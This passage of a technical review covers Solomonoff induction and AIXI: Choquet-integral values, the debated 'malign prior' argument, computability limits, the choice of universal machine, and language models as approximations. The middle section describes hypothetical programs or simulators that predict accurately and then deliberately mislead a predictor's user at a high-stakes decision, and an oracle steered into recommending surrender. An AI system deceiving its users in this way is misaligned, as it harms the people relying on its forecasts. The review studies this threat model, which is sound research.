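For example, the toy machine from the first section prints zeros forever with probability 1/2, ones forever with probability 1/4, and a single 1 followed by nothing with probability 1/4. Suppose that endless zeros have a utility of 0.4, endless ones have a utility of 1, and the worst sequence beginning with 1 has a utility of 0.2. A utility of at least 0.2 is certain. The machine guarantees at least any given level between 0.2 and 0.4 with probability 3/4, and at least any given level between 0.4 and 1 with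 probability 1/4. The integral is therefore 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.5. If an ending counted as 0, the expected utility would be 0.45. If the probabilities of the next bit were rescaled at each step to leave out endings, it would be 0.7.

Wyeth and Hutter prove that the Choquet integral of the discounted rewards equals AIXI's usual value when 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative. In that case, the worst continuation of any history is all zeros, which has the same value as no continuation. When rewards range from −1 to 0, the worst continuation is a reward of −1 forever, so the Choquet values are those in the last column of the table. With the Choquet integral, shifting all the rewards no longer makes the agent prefer that the history end.

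Assuming the worst does not always make the agent more cautious. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, action 1 gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 but has a 50 per cent chance of ending the sequence each time. With weights of 2^−t, always choosing action 1 has a value of 1, and always choosing action 2 has a value of only 2/3 by the usual formula. The Choquet integral is calculated as if the lowest possible reward, which is 1 here, continued after an ending. This raises the value of always choosing action 2 to 4/3, so the agent takes the risk.

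### General utility functions and what a program can calculate

Wyeth and Hutter replace AIXI's reward signal with any continuous utility function, which may assign values to both finite and infinite histories. Continuity means that if two histories agree for long enough, their utilities are nearly equal. To define average utility, they use the fact that every semimeasure corresponds to an ordinary probability measure over finite and infinite sequences together. *Universal semimeasures* (Hay, 2007) had also stated this result. A Choquet integral is the special case in which a finite history has the same utility as its worst infinite continuation. If the end of a history is interpreted as the agent's death, designers may give the finite history some other utility.

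If the utility function isn't continuous, there may be no best policy even if utility is bounded. Suppose an agent receives utility 1 − 1/t for first pressing a button at step t, and 0 if it never does. Waiting one more step is always better than pressing now, as it was for Hutter's worker who kept postponing the holiday. Continuity rules this out. It also rules out de Blanc's problem, because a continuous utility function must be bounded if there are only finitely many possible actions and percepts.

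The two readings also differ in what a program can calculate. If u is nonnegative and continuous, and both u and the probabilities of histories are computable from below, then the Choquet value is computable from below. A program can keep raising its estimates of the guaranteed utilities and their probabilities, so its estimate of the value only increases. The highest value that any policy can achieve is also computable from below.

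This can fail on the death reading. With rewards from −1 to 0, when a program raises its estimate of a percept's probability, it also adds negative reward, so its estimate of the value falls. The probability that a history ends at x causes a similar difficulty because it equals the probability of reaching x minus the probability of continuing. Estimates of both keep rising, so their difference can rise or fall.

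The practical gain is modest because existing methods for approximating AIXI do not need a value that is computable from below. Wyeth and Hutter say, however, that this property can help show that a version of AIXI with limited computing time approaches the ideal.

They also concede that treating missing probability as ignorance does not by itself justify assuming the worst. In his post, Wyeth sees no obvious philosophical reason for such pessimism. One commenter replies that an agent cannot steer outcomes it knows nothing about, so they will probably be worse than those it can control. Wyeth is more sympathetic to rescaling, the change that allowed the universal mixture to learn rules for part of a sequence. But the rescaled mixture is computable only in the limit, and Sterkenburg asks why anyone who accepts that would not simply mix all measures computable in the limit.

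## The argument that the prior's predictions can be manipulated (2016 to 2026)

Rescaling removes the endings from the mixture's forecasts but keeps its programs, some of which may be a danger to anyone who relies on the forecasts. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano argued that short programs can contain whole civilisations, some of which would want to mislead people who make decisions with the universal prior. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) states the argument more fully, with objections and replies. The argument is informal and has been debated mostly on internet forums. LessWrong's *Malign Prior Arguments*, an index from February 2026, lists ten posts.

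### The premises

Suppose someone feeds the bits from a camera to the universal mixture and uses its forecasts to make an important decision. The honest hypothesis is a program that simulates our universe and reads off what the camera records. Christiano's argument is that this program has dangerous rivals:

1. A short program can simulate a whole universe, because the prior penalises a program's length but not its running time.
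2. In some simple universes, beings with goals evolve and gradually take control of much of their surroundings.
3. Some of these beings work out that a short program describes their universe, so that their own behaviour affects the universal prior. They also realise that people elsewhere may use that prior to make decisions.
4. They can find places in their universe that a short program might read as its output, and write there the same bits that the camera records.
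5. They keep the predictions accurate until an important decision, then write whatever will lead to the decision they prefer.
6. Together, the programs that contain such beings have as much weight as the honest hypothesis, or more.

To show how a civilisation could control a program's output, Xu imagines a program that simulates our universe. Every hour from the year 2100, it prints a 1 if there is a cubic metre of iron on the Moon, and a 0 otherwise. By moving the iron, people could make it print any message. This program is too long to have much weight, but beings in a simpler universe could look for places that take fewer bits to describe.

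Xu argues that a program can make correct predictions for a long time and then false ones without its code specifying the switch. The code contains only a universe's laws and starting conditions and a rule for reading the output, and the universe's inhabitants decide when to lie. This is Xu's reply to the objection that such a program must be longer than one that always predicts correctly.

A second objection is that civilisations with different goals would cancel each other out. Xu answers that the prior's weight falls exponentially with program length, so a single simple universe may have most of the influence over any decision. Even 100 equally influential civilisations could avoid conflict if each acted with a probability of 1 per cent.

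### Counting the bits

A hypothesis ten bits shorter than its rival starts with 1,024 times the rival's weight and keeps that advantage as long as both predict the data correctly. The sixth premise therefore depends on the lengths of two descriptions.

| What takes up bits | Honest hypothesis | Manipulating hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| The universe | Our laws and starting conditions | A simple universe where reasoners evolve |
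| Where to read the data | The planet, the camera, the starting time and the encoding | A place where the inhabitants can write, and a starting time |
| The inhabitants' choices | None | The odds that they try this and pick this camera's data |

The manipulating program does not have to describe the camera, because the inhabitants of the universe it simulates find the camera themselves. They may need an astronomical amount of computation, but the prior ignores running time. If one such civilisation in a million tries to manipulate the prior, that adds 20 bits to the program's effective length. If each of those picks its target at random from a trillion important sequences, that adds another 40 bits.

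Nobody has measured the quantities involved, but suppose for illustration that each universe takes 400 bits to describe, the place where the inhabitants write takes 50, and their choices take 60. The manipulating hypothesis is then 510 bits long. If the camera's location takes 300 bits, the honest hypothesis is 700 bits long and its weight is negligible. If the location takes only 100 bits, the honest hypothesis is 500 bits long and outweighs its rival by 1,024 to 1. When the two universes have equally long descriptions, the manipulating hypothesis has more weight if the camera's location takes more bits than the writing place and choices together. Any difference in the length of those descriptions also affects the result.

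Xu roughly estimates the length of a program based on the Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive. Programmers who compete to write the shortest code have implemented the game in as few as 6 bytes. Xu adds 8 bytes for a starting pattern from which intelligent life might grow and 2 for a rule that reads one cell at long intervals, for a total of 16 bytes, or 128 bits. He considers anything from 10 to 1,000 bytes reasonable. By contrast, he estimates that the observations contain a million bytes of information or more, since they must show that someone is using this version of the prior for an important decision.

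These two figures are not directly comparable because a program much shorter than a million bytes might generate a million bytes of observations, and the 16-byte figure excludes the probability that the inhabitants choose to write those observations. Xu admits to some "cart-horse issues" in the second estimate.

He also argues that the inhabitants can concentrate their efforts. They gain nothing by predicting data in universes where nobody uses the prior, or where people use a universal machine on which the inhabitants' own universe has a long description. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a suitable machine, and that one decision in a thousand is important. By these estimates, the inhabitants gain an advantage of 30 to 40 bits by ignoring the other universes and decisions.

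*Response to What does the universal prior actually look like*, a forum post to which Christiano replied at length, argues that a hypothesis without manipulators can have this advantage too. A short program could search through universes for data on which important decisions depend and print it faithfully, without needing inhabitants to choose it. This program and the manipulators' hypothesis would then need the same number of bits to pick out this camera from all the important data, so that term cancels. In the discussion, the post's author estimated the remaining terms.

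| What the program has to include | Estimate in bits | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoners evolve | 18 | 10–50 |
| The output has not started before they can act | 18 | 10–30 |
| They guess correctly how to control it | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to copy important data | 15 | 8–35 |
| They later decide to mislead | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for manipulation | 96 | 47–277 |
| Direct search for important data | 30 | 18–100 |

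On these estimates, the direct search is 66 bits shorter, so it has about 7 × 10^19 times the weight. But the ranges for the two totals overlap, and they are only the author's 50 per cent intervals for where each estimate might end up after another hour's thought.

Christiano objected to the first three rows. He argued that the manipulating program could instead search through universes for a striking pattern that a civilisation would have to create deliberately, like a beacon. He thought it extremely likely that such a pattern takes fewer bits to describe than "data on which an important decision depends". The author then lowered the estimate from 40 bits to 25, but suspected that the two searches differ by only 8 to 15 bits. Christiano also noted that the 20 bits for the inhabitants' decisions imply only one civilisation in a million would try, which he found surprisingly low but "not totally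 indefensible".

### Why the data's location takes bits to describe

Cole Wyeth at first rejected the argument. He accepted that the manipulating programs might have a large weight, but thought this weight would correctly reflect the evidence. In his view, if the universal prior gives a high probability to the data coming from a simulation whose owners may interfere, its user should take that possibility seriously rather than regard it as an attack.

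Wyeth (2025) explains in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* why he no longer finds this convincing. Anything that makes predictions about our universe must be part of it, so we know that the data reach a predictor somewhere. Solomonoff's mixture doesn't assume this, so under its prior the data could just as well come from inside a star or a cloud of dust. A hypothesis that describes our universe directly therefore needs extra bits to specify that the data come from a sensor attached to a robot or a brain. Simulators who want to influence decisions would only simulate decision-makers, so their hypothesis doesn't need extra bits for most of that information.

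Wyeth does not know whether the bits saved in this way outnumber the bits needed to describe the simulators' universe. He compares the argument to a case for God in which a being surprised to be a thinking creature and not a rock might conclude that a creator with a special interest in thinking creatures had made it. He once expected Solomonoff induction to reject such reasoning as too complicated, but now believes it would give the reasoning more weight than we should.

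Wyeth also quotes a reply to his earlier position from Wei Dai, who imagines a civilisation running a trillion physical copies of the predictor's world. If picking out one copy takes no more bits than picking out the original planet, each copy has about the same weight as the original, and together they have far more. Wyeth denies that running a trillion simulations increases the civilisation's weight a trillionfold. Picking out one item from a list of a trillion takes about 40 bits, which cancels the advantage of having a trillion copies.

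They also disagree about what the predictor would learn over time. Wyeth points out that only a limited number of moments have short descriptions, so moments at which simulators are likely to intervene become rarer. A predictor that never sees interference should eventually conclude that it is not in such a simulation, though this might take many years. Wei Dai suggests that the simulators could stop each copy after interfering with it and start a new one that matches the untouched world so far, so that the copies' combined weight would not fall.

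Wyeth still thinks the prior is probably not malign in practice. For the manipulation to work, the simulators' universe must be simple, must produce intelligent life fairly early, and must have enough computing power. Its inhabitants must also care a great deal about other universes and may have to coordinate with rival manipulators. He says only that the argument has no obvious logical flaw.

### How the error bounds allow a costly mistake

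Even if every premise is true, dominance still limits the mixture's total loss, but it does not limit which predictions are wrong.

Suppose that the honest hypothesis describes a deterministic source and takes 50 bits, so the mixture makes at most 50 mistakes on the whole sequence. A manipulating program takes 40 bits. The mixture's user makes 10,000 guesses, and each wrong guess costs $1, except for one guess that settles a $1 million decision. Suppose also that by the time of that decision, all programs except these two have made a false prediction and been eliminated. The mixture has then lost about 40 bits.

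Of the two programs left, the manipulating one has 1,024 times the weight, so the mixture gives its false forecast a probability of about 0.999. The user acts on the forecast and loses $1 million. When the true outcome arrives, the mixture incurs another 10 bits of loss, for a total of 50 bits, the most that dominance permits. The manipulating program's weight drops to zero, and all later forecasts are correct.

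If 50 mistakes fell at random among the 10,000 guesses, there would be a 0.5 per cent chance that one affected the $1 million decision, and the expected loss would be about $5,000. A manipulator needs only one mistake and can choose when to make it. Hutter's loss bounds don't rule this out, because they measure losses in units of the largest possible loss, which is $1 million here. But they do limit how often it can happen. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight, so manipulators with a total lead of ten bits over the honest hypothesis can cause at most ten wrong guesses.

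In the discussion of Wyeth's post, one participant cited the error bounds as evidence that a universal predictor behaves sensibly. Another replied that a program with its own goals could stay well within the bounds and time its false predictions carefully, and said they might pay $400 for a post explaining why the bounds rule this out.

The same participant added that a program could lie about actions that the agent is unlikely to take. The program might never lose any weight for the lie, and the result would resemble a dogmatic prior. Wyeth likewise notes that false promises lose credibility once they are broken, whereas a threat can remain credible for longer because the agent may never test it.

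### Could the inhabitants know what to write?

The fourth premise requires the inhabitants to know which bits to write and where. *Response to What does the universal prior actually look like* argues that they cannot know where. A program's output has no effect on the universe it simulates, so the inhabitants cannot learn by observation which part of their universe the program reads. And for every program that prints a 1 in a given situation, another of the same length prints a 0.

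Christiano replied that the inhabitants only have to make the correct bits appear in the output of enough programs, and that they can write in many places at once, so they don't need to identify the right program. The possibility that 0 and 1 are reversed halves the weight of the honest hypothesis as well, so it doesn't affect the comparison. He also thought that a short rule could locate a deliberately built signal much more easily than an ordinary camera whose makers knew nothing about such programs.

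In *Am I confused about the "malign universal prior" argument?*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist (2024) doubts that the inhabitants could work out which bits to write. Their universe is computable but the universal prior is not, so they cannot simulate anyone who uses the exact prior, though accounts of the argument often describe them as searching for such users. They could simulate people who use a computable substitute, but nostalgebraist sees two problems with that.

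First, the substitute would have to run many programs, including the one that contains the inhabitants, so their simulation of its user would contain a slower copy of their own universe. By the time the simulation reached the moment when the user reads their output, that moment would be far in their past. Second, a method that people can use in practice has to favour fast programs. Simulating an entire universe to predict one camera is extremely slow, so a practical method would give the inhabitants' program little weight. On this view, civilisations cannot reason about the exact prior well enough to use their influence over it, and they have no influence over the practical methods they can reason about.

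Several people replied that the inhabitants can reason about a predictor without simulating it. One commenter compared them to one of ten expert advisers to a government, who can guess what will win the government's trust without building a copy of it. Another commenter pointed to programs that approximate the universal prior from below, but nostalgebraist answered that nobody can tell how close the approximations are. The post had allowed that the inhabitants might know enough to influence a search they could not carry out themselves, but objected that no account of the argument had shown that this was possible.

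In the earlier exchange, Christiano had said he was imagining a system that reasons abstractly about what the universal prior would predict without running all the programs, much as a mathematician can reason about an object without computing it. This avoids the endless nesting of simulations but weakens the third premise, because the inhabitants now have a motive only if the system's conclusions about them depend closely enough on what they do. Christiano conceded that the argument fails if no civilisation finds this dependence strong enough.

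### A simpler argument about being simulated

Matolcsi (2024) argues in *"The Solomonoff Prior is Malign" is a special case of a simpler argument* that the premises about short programs are not essential. He imagines an honest, superintelligent oracle whose makers are considering war with an alien civilisation. They ask it how likely their president is to approve of the decision ten years later if they fight, and how likely if they give in. War looks better by ordinary reasoning.

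The oracle, however, reasons that simulating only an oracle and its observations takes little compute, and that someone might run millions of simulations of such important moments. It concludes that it is probably in one of them. It then infers that the most likely simulators have values closer to the aliens' than to the humans', and would show it an approving president only if it recommended giving in. It therefore predicts that giving in will turn out better. If the oracle is actually in the real world, the simulators have changed a real decision.

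In Matolcsi's version, the simulators have influence because they run many simulations. In Christiano's, a single simulation may be enough if a short program can describe the universe and the simulation's location in it. Matolcsi considers the two arguments otherwise the same, and regards weighting by description length as one way to compare simulations in an infinite universe.

He mostly blames the question the humans asked. They wanted the probability of a good result, but they should have weighted each possibility by how much depends on the decision. Suppose the oracle is 99.9 per cent sure it is in a simulation with one unit of resources at stake, and sees a 0.1 per cent chance that it is in the real world with a billion units at stake. Weighted by the stakes, the real world counts about a million times as much, so the humans should act as if the oracle were in the real world.

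This remedy works only if value grows roughly in proportion to the resources. Under a bounded utility function, which de Blanc recommended for agents with universal priors, a billion units might be worth only 100 times as much as one. The simulation would then count about ten times as much as the real world, and the manipulation would succeed.

In response to Matolcsi's version, a commenter on Wyeth's post objected that if every kind of simulator exists somewhere, learning that one is in a simulation reveals nothing about what the simulators want. Wyeth replied that simulating civilisations may have some values in common, which would push their influence in one direction.

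### Does the problem need the exact prior?

Xu suggests that the argument may not matter in practice, because the Solomonoff prior is so hard to compute. A prior that also penalises running time would give less weight to programs in which a civilisation has to evolve, understand its physics and study other universes before it can write anything useful. Xu does not expect this to remove the problem entirely, since some universe might produce very fast reasoners. He also reports Evan Hubinger's argument that even a fast program may contain a slower one, because searching for a fast predictor can take longer than accepting a slower one. The fastest method overall may therefore leave spare computation that the predictor could use for its own purposes.

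A participant in the discussion of Wyeth's post favoured a stricter limit, which gives equal weight to all programs up to a certain length and stops each one after a fixed number of steps. This version is computable, and similar error bounds hold against every program within the limits. A critic replied that the time limit would exclude any full simulation of our universe, so the predictor would have to find another program that works, possibly a good general predictor that has goals. The defender doubted this, because a general predictor that has to run a second program is rarely the shortest way to get that program's output.

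A long review of Xu's post goes furthest in extending the argument to bounded reasoners. The reviewer says the argument requires an agent that prefers simple explanations, is intelligent enough to estimate what civilisations in other universes are like, and uses hypotheses that refer directly to its own observations. Such hypotheses must explain why the agent sees the world from its particular position, and the simulation hypothesis offers a short explanation. The reviewer expects the problem to affect any sufficiently powerful agent of this kind, including one that penalises slow programs or uses a neural network. A commenter replied that people don't reason like this, and that no argument about distant simulators would persuade him to stab his family. The reviewer answered that people have done equally counterintuitive things because they believed gods would otherwise send them to hell.

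## What survives when the ideal must be computed and a machine chosen (2015 to 2026)

The dispute about manipulation depends partly on whether the argument still applies to a predictor that someone could run. The same question arises for the guarantees, because the bounds on regret and mistakes are theorems about the exact universal mixture, which no program can compute. A usable predictor has to be a program, and someone has to choose the universal machine that determines the lengths of its hypotheses.

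### Putnam's diagonal argument

In 1963, Hilary Putnam attacked Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, which was meant to give a formal rule for how strongly evidence supports a prediction. In Sterkenburg's restatement of the attack, a universal method should eventually detect every computable pattern and should itself be computable, but no method can do both.

To prove this, we can take any computable predictor p and build a sequence one bit at a time. At each step, we run p on the bits so far and choose a next bit to which p gives a probability of at most 1/2. A program can do this by running p, so the sequence is computable. But p never gives the correct next bit a probability above 1/2, so its forecasts never converge on the sequence, and it incurs at least one bit of log loss per step. A forecaster that runs the construction incurs no loss, so p's regret grows without limit.

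The resulting sequence may look ordinary. Laplace's rule, one of the simple rivals in the betting games, gives a 1 the probability 1/2 before any data. If the construction chooses 0 whenever there is a tie, the first digit is 0. The rule then gives a 1 the probability 1/3, so the construction chooses 1, which restores the tie. The sequence is therefore 010101…, and Laplace's rule never gives the correct next digit a probability above 1/2. Over the first 1,000 digits it loses about 1,005 bits, slightly more than the 1,000 bits lost by assigning probability 1/2 every time.

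The contradicting sequence in Game 3 is constructed in the same way. A mixture over all computable measures meets Putnam's first requirement, so it cannot meet the second.

### Why semimeasures do not escape it

Levin's larger class of semimeasures contains its own universal member, M, but this does not solve the problem. A predictor needs M's forecasts as well as its probabilities for whole strings, and Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate the forecasts from below.

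Suppose a program could approximate M's forecasts from below, with estimates that never fall. We could use it to check longer and longer runs of ones in parallel until its estimate for a further 1 exceeds 1/2. The search must succeed, because an endless run of ones is computable and M's forecasts converge on every computable sequence. Since the estimates never fall, M's actual probability for a further 1 is also above 1/2. We then write a 0 after that run and start again with a new run of ones. Repeating this forever produces a computable sequence, so M's forecasts should converge on it. But M gives each of the infinitely many zeros a probability below 1/2, so its forecasts do not converge, and the assumed program cannot exist.

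*On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2017) shows that M's forecasts are limit-computable, like the reflective oracle described earlier, so nobody can tell when a program's estimate is close to the right value. Suppose that after an hour the program has found inputs that print x, with a total weight of 0.004. Those that print a 1 next have a weight of 0.003, so the program's forecast for a 1 is 0.75. If another input, with weight 0.006, prints x followed by a 0 after a year of running, the forecast drops to 0.3.

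Leike and Hutter place several versions of the predictor and the agent on the same scale.

| What a program has to approximate | How far it can get |
|---|---|
| M's probability for a string | From below |
| M's forecasts, rescaled or not | Only in the limit |
| Forecasts from a mixture of only the programs that print forever | Not even in the limit, for some machines |
| The best policy in a known computable environment | In the limit, or computably if an error of ε is acceptable |
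| AIXI with an error of ε | In the limit |
| Exact AIXI | Not computable on any machine, and possibly not even in the limit |

The proof that AIXI is uncomputable adapts Putnam's argument to an agent. If AIXI's policy were computable, there would be a computable environment that gives a reward of 0 for as long as the agent follows that policy and 1 forever after its first deviation. AIXI gives this environment some weight w, so the value it expects from deviating is always at least w. But AIXI learns to predict its own rewards, so the value it expects from following its own policy falls towards 0. Once this value is below w, AIXI must deviate from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

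Allowing an error of ε makes the task easier because the agent no longer has to determine whether two actions are exactly equally good. Leike and Hutter state in their abstract that AIXI is not limit-computable, but they prove this for agents that know a particular environment, which a program can only approximate from below. For AIXI, they prove only that on some machines its policy is at least as hard to compute as the halting problem. That doesn't rule out limit-computability, because some limit-computable functions are that hard too.

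Leike and Hutter argue that an ideal agent is useless unless ordinary programs can approximate it, so they require the ideal to be limit-computable. AIXI with an error of ε meets this requirement, and so does a variant of BayesExp that they construct, which is also weakly asymptotically optimal. The definition of value in Hutter's 2005 book does worse because it counts rewards only in histories that never end. An agent using it would choose a reward of 0.01 followed by an endless history with no further reward over a reward of 1 after which the history ends.

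### How large a computable predictor has to be

A computable predictor must fail on some sequences, but it might still learn every pattern that matters. In *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006), Shane Legg studied what a predictor loses by being computable. He first points out that a very simple predictor can learn some extremely complex sequences. For example, a predictor that always predicts 0 succeeds on every sequence that eventually becomes all zeros, however complex its beginning.

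Learning all sequences up to a given complexity is much harder. The program that builds Putnam's sequence needs only the code for p and a fixed number of extra bits, c. So p fails on some sequence whose complexity exceeds p's by at most c bits. If p learns every sequence of complexity up to n, p's complexity must therefore be at least about n.

A predictor of roughly that size is also enough. Let h be the number of programs of up to n bits that print forever. Writing down h takes at most n + 1 bits. At each step, the predictor runs all programs of up to n bits until h of them have printed one more bit than the predictor has received. After some point, only the programs that print forever can print that many bits, so the predictor can follow the first of these that fits the data. But no program can calculate h for every n, so the argument proves that a good predictor exists for each n without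 giving a way to find it.

### Neth's dilemma

Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, argues that defenders of the universal prior give incompatible answers to two familiar complaints. The first complaint is that the prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine. Defenders answer with the convergence theorem, which shows that if a computable measure generates the data, the forecasts of the different versions converge with probability one. The second complaint is that the prior is uncomputable, and defenders answer that people can use computable approximations. Neth objects that these approximations need not converge.

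In this argument, an approximation is any computable probability measure used in place of the ideal. For each such measure, Putnam's construction gives an infinite computable sequence whose successive bits never get a probability above 1/2, so the measure gives the whole sequence probability zero. Two approximations may give probability zero to different computable sequences, whether they come from different machines or from different ways of cutting short the calculation on one machine.

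Suppose one forecaster treats every sequence as fair coin tosses, while another gives half its weight to the coin and half to "zeros forever". After ten zeros, the first still gives another 0 a probability of 1/2, while the second gives it more than 0.999. As the zeros continue, the largest difference between their probabilities for any event approaches 1, the maximum, because the second becomes almost certain of an endless run of zeros, which the first considers impossible. From the start, the second forecaster gave this outcome a probability of one half. Neth cites a more general 2018 theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one measure gives positive probability to something the other rules out, it also gives positive probability to the two becoming as far apart as possible on shared evidence.

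Approximations would converge if one accepted only those that agree about which events have probability zero. But each would rule out some computable sequences in advance, which the universal prior was meant to avoid. Anyone using the prior must therefore give up either guaranteed convergence or practical use.

Neth also considers someone who claims to hold the exact universal prior and to use approximations only to report it. That would avoid the dilemma if a person or machine could hold an uncomputable prior. Neth doubts that either could, because a physical agent can apparently represent and act on only computable probabilities.

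Two approximations still converge to the forecasts of the computable measure that generates the data if both give that measure positive weight, whatever their other differences. Convergence can fail only for sources that at least one of them leaves out.

### Does more computing time help?

A defender can answer that an approximation need not stay fixed. For any particular history, a long enough calculation brings the forecast close to M's, so a predictor whose computing time keeps growing might seem to have M's guarantee.

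But the predictor has to give its forecast before the next bit arrives, so it needs a rule for when to stop calculating. Sterkenburg points out that if a program can follow this rule, the procedure is a computable predictor and Putnam's argument applies to it, even if the rule doubles the computing time at every step. If no program can follow the rule, the predictor is no more usable than M. For any fixed history, the forecast converges as computing time goes to infinity, but no computable schedule of stopping times makes the forecasts converge along every computable sequence.

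With extra time, a computable predictor can offer a weaker guarantee, a limit on its regret against all reasonably fast forecasters. Suppose a mixture includes every program that delivers its next forecast within n² steps after seeing n bits, and replaces any program that misses this limit with a fair coin from then on. If the weights are computable, so is the mixture, and dominance limits its regret against every forecaster that keeps to the limit. Some computable sequence still defeats it, but any forecaster that predicts that sequence perfectly must sometimes take more than n² steps. Raising the limit to n³ covers more rivals. Although computable, the mixture may be far too slow in practice.

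### Choosing the machine

The choice of machine matters most when there is little data. Suppose someone has seen ten zeros and considers only two hypotheses, "zeros forever" and "ten zeros, then ones". On an ordinary machine, the first might take 10 bits and the second 20, so the odds are 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a 0. On another universal machine, the lengths could be reversed, and the odds would be 1,024 to 1 that the next bit is a 1.

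Neth connects this with a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. Every emerald observed so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". The first hypothesis seems simpler, but only in a language that has a basic word for green and not for grue. Similarly, a universal machine makes some hypotheses short by treating certain operations as basic.

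The eleventh bit refutes one of the two hypotheses, but a machine can also have short programs for changes after 20 zeros, 30 zeros and so on. The invariance theorem limits the total harm. If one machine needs a header of 1,000 bits to imitate another, its mixture's log loss never exceeds the other's by more than 1,000 bits. That is negligible over a billion bits, but the limit doesn't usefully protect a doctor with 200 yes-or-no results, because a forecaster who gives each result a probability of one half loses only 200 bits. Neth adds that the user must decide how to encode something like the state of the stock market as bits, which can also affect the forecasts.

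Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to find a natural weighting of machines without choosing one first. He reasoned that unnatural machines should be hard for other machines to imitate. His process starts with any universal machine, feeds it random bits until it imitates another, then does the same with that one, and so on. If the long-run share of time spent on each machine converged, it would measure how natural that machine is. Averaging over machines with these shares as weights would then give every string a probability that doesn't depend on any particular machine.

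Müller proved that the process has no such stable distribution on the set of all machines. He adds that the reason has a physical interpretation, which suggests that every other attempt to remove the dependence on the choice of machine must fail in principle, but this further claim is not proved. He also found that restricting the process to some smaller classes of machines can remove part of the dependence, but then someone has to choose the class. Rathmanner and Hutter also looked for a natural machine, but Neth considers their search inconclusive. Even if a convincing natural machine were found, someone would still have to choose which computable approximation to use on it.

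Subjectivists hold the common Bayesian view that a prior expresses assumptions, so they don't need to solve this problem. For them, choosing a machine is one more way of making assumptions. Their view goes back to Frank Ramsey, Bruno de Finetti and Leonard Savage, and it holds that rationality requires only that a person's probabilities fit together and respond correctly to evidence. Neth quotes Savage as saying that the lack of guaranteed agreement between honest people "does not distress me". Putnam's argument affects subjectivists too, since people with computable priors can count on converging only if they share some assumptions about the world. But subjectivists never claimed to have a prior without assumptions, so this doesn't contradict their view.

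### Simplicity or dominance

Sterkenburg argues that the universal prior predicts well because of dominance, not because it favours simple hypotheses. Many defenders would cite that preference for simplicity as the reason the prior isn't just another set of assumptions. He starts from the fact, described earlier, that the same class of mixtures results from definitions in which program length plays no such role. He adds that a preference for short descriptions is empty until someone specifies the kind of description. Any predictor that gives a string probability q corresponds to a code in which the string takes about −log₂ q bits. For example, Laplace's rule gives 0000 a probability of 1/5 and 0101 a probability of 1/30, so they take about 2.3 and 4.9 bits in its code. Laplace's rule therefore also favours strings with short descriptions in its own code, yet it never learns to predict 010101….

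Defenders reply that Kolmogorov complexity is special because a universal machine can use every other program's way of compressing a string by adding a header. Hutter's 2003 argument for weights of 2^−K(ν) has the same basis. Suppose someone proposes other weights w(ν), and a program of 50 bits can approximate them from below. One can use these weights to build a code for the hypotheses, so K(ν) is at most −log₂ w(ν) plus 50 bits and a constant. Switching to 2^−K(ν) therefore raises the regret bound for any hypothesis by little more than 50 bits at most, and may lower it for some hypotheses by far more.

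This is a good reason to use these weights if one wants nearly the best bound for every hypothesis at once, but it does not show that simple hypotheses are more likely to be true. The argument applies dominance again, to weightings instead of forecasts, and so supports Sterkenburg's account of why the method works. Still, some preference for simplicity is unavoidable. Since the weights add up to at most one, fewer than 1,000 hypotheses can each have a weight above 1/1000, and all but finitely many of the long programs must have tiny weights. But one could weight the first million hypotheses in reverse order of simplicity, and the regret against each would still stay below a constant.

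Sterkenburg also questions the move to uncomputable predictors. If we no longer require a predictor to be computable, a plain mixture over all computable measures also learns from every computable source. Its probabilities sum to one, and its assumption that a computable measure generates the data is easier to understand than the corresponding assumption about semimeasures.

Leike and Hutter, by contrast, agree with Rathmanner and Hutter that Solomonoff's method arguably solves the problem of induction. They grant that AIXI can only serve as an ideal, but point out that it has inspired impressive applications. In 1997, Solomonoff called algorithmic probability a "gold standard" for systems that learn from data.

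Sterkenburg objects that such a standard gives little guidance. For any computable method, one can design a universal machine and a time limit that make the method count as an approximation to the universal prior. The advice to approximate the ideal then means including as many hypotheses as possible, and he asks, "did we need all this math for that?" The mixture with a limit of n² steps suggests a partial answer. Once the rivals and their weights are stated, a researcher can use the mathematics to calculate an exact bound on regret, but not to decide which rivals to include or to predict which of two approximations will do better on the next thousand observations.

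Sterkenburg applies the same criticism to Mingard and colleagues' 2025 study of neural networks that learn functions with yes-or-no inputs and outputs. A network with randomly chosen parameters is much more likely to compute a function if a standard compression algorithm can describe it briefly, and the researchers suggest a link with Solomonoff induction. Sterkenburg finds the result interesting because this bias may suit real data. But the bias is towards what one particular algorithm compresses well, and he thinks researchers should ask which kinds of data it suits.

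### Language models as approximations

Some researchers now make a similar claim about large language models, the neural networks that learn to predict the next piece of a text. *Large Language Models as Computable Approximations to Solomonoff Induction* (Wan and Mei, 2025) treats a trained model as a program that decodes compressed text, and defines a prior from the lengths of such programs. This prior never exceeds M, and it rises towards M as training reduces the model's loss, but the paper gives no limit on how far below M it remains. The paper also builds the model's parameters into the universal machine, which puts 112 billion bits into the constant for a model with 7 billion 16-bit parameters. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites an experiment in which transformers, the networks behind most language models, predicted the output of randomly chosen programs better than other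 networks did, though they did worse on sequences of unfamiliar lengths. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (Troiani and Murfet, 2026) proves that M gives any data at least a fixed fraction of the probability that a computable Bayesian model gives it, provided the model meets some technical conditions. This limits how far M can fall behind the model, but not the reverse. The title of *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) rejects the comparison. Even if a language model approximates a universal mixture, only part of the guarantee applies to it, as *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (2026) shows. If the approximation error is small, the extra prediction error is also small on average over the prior, but it may be large in an environment with little weight. For example, an average excess of 0.01 bits is compatible with an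 excess of 10,000 bits in an environment whose weight is one in a million. The model may therefore predict well on data like its training data and still fail badly on a rare kind of sequence that M would learn. Because the model is computable, Putnam's construction also yields a sequence that it never learns to predict.
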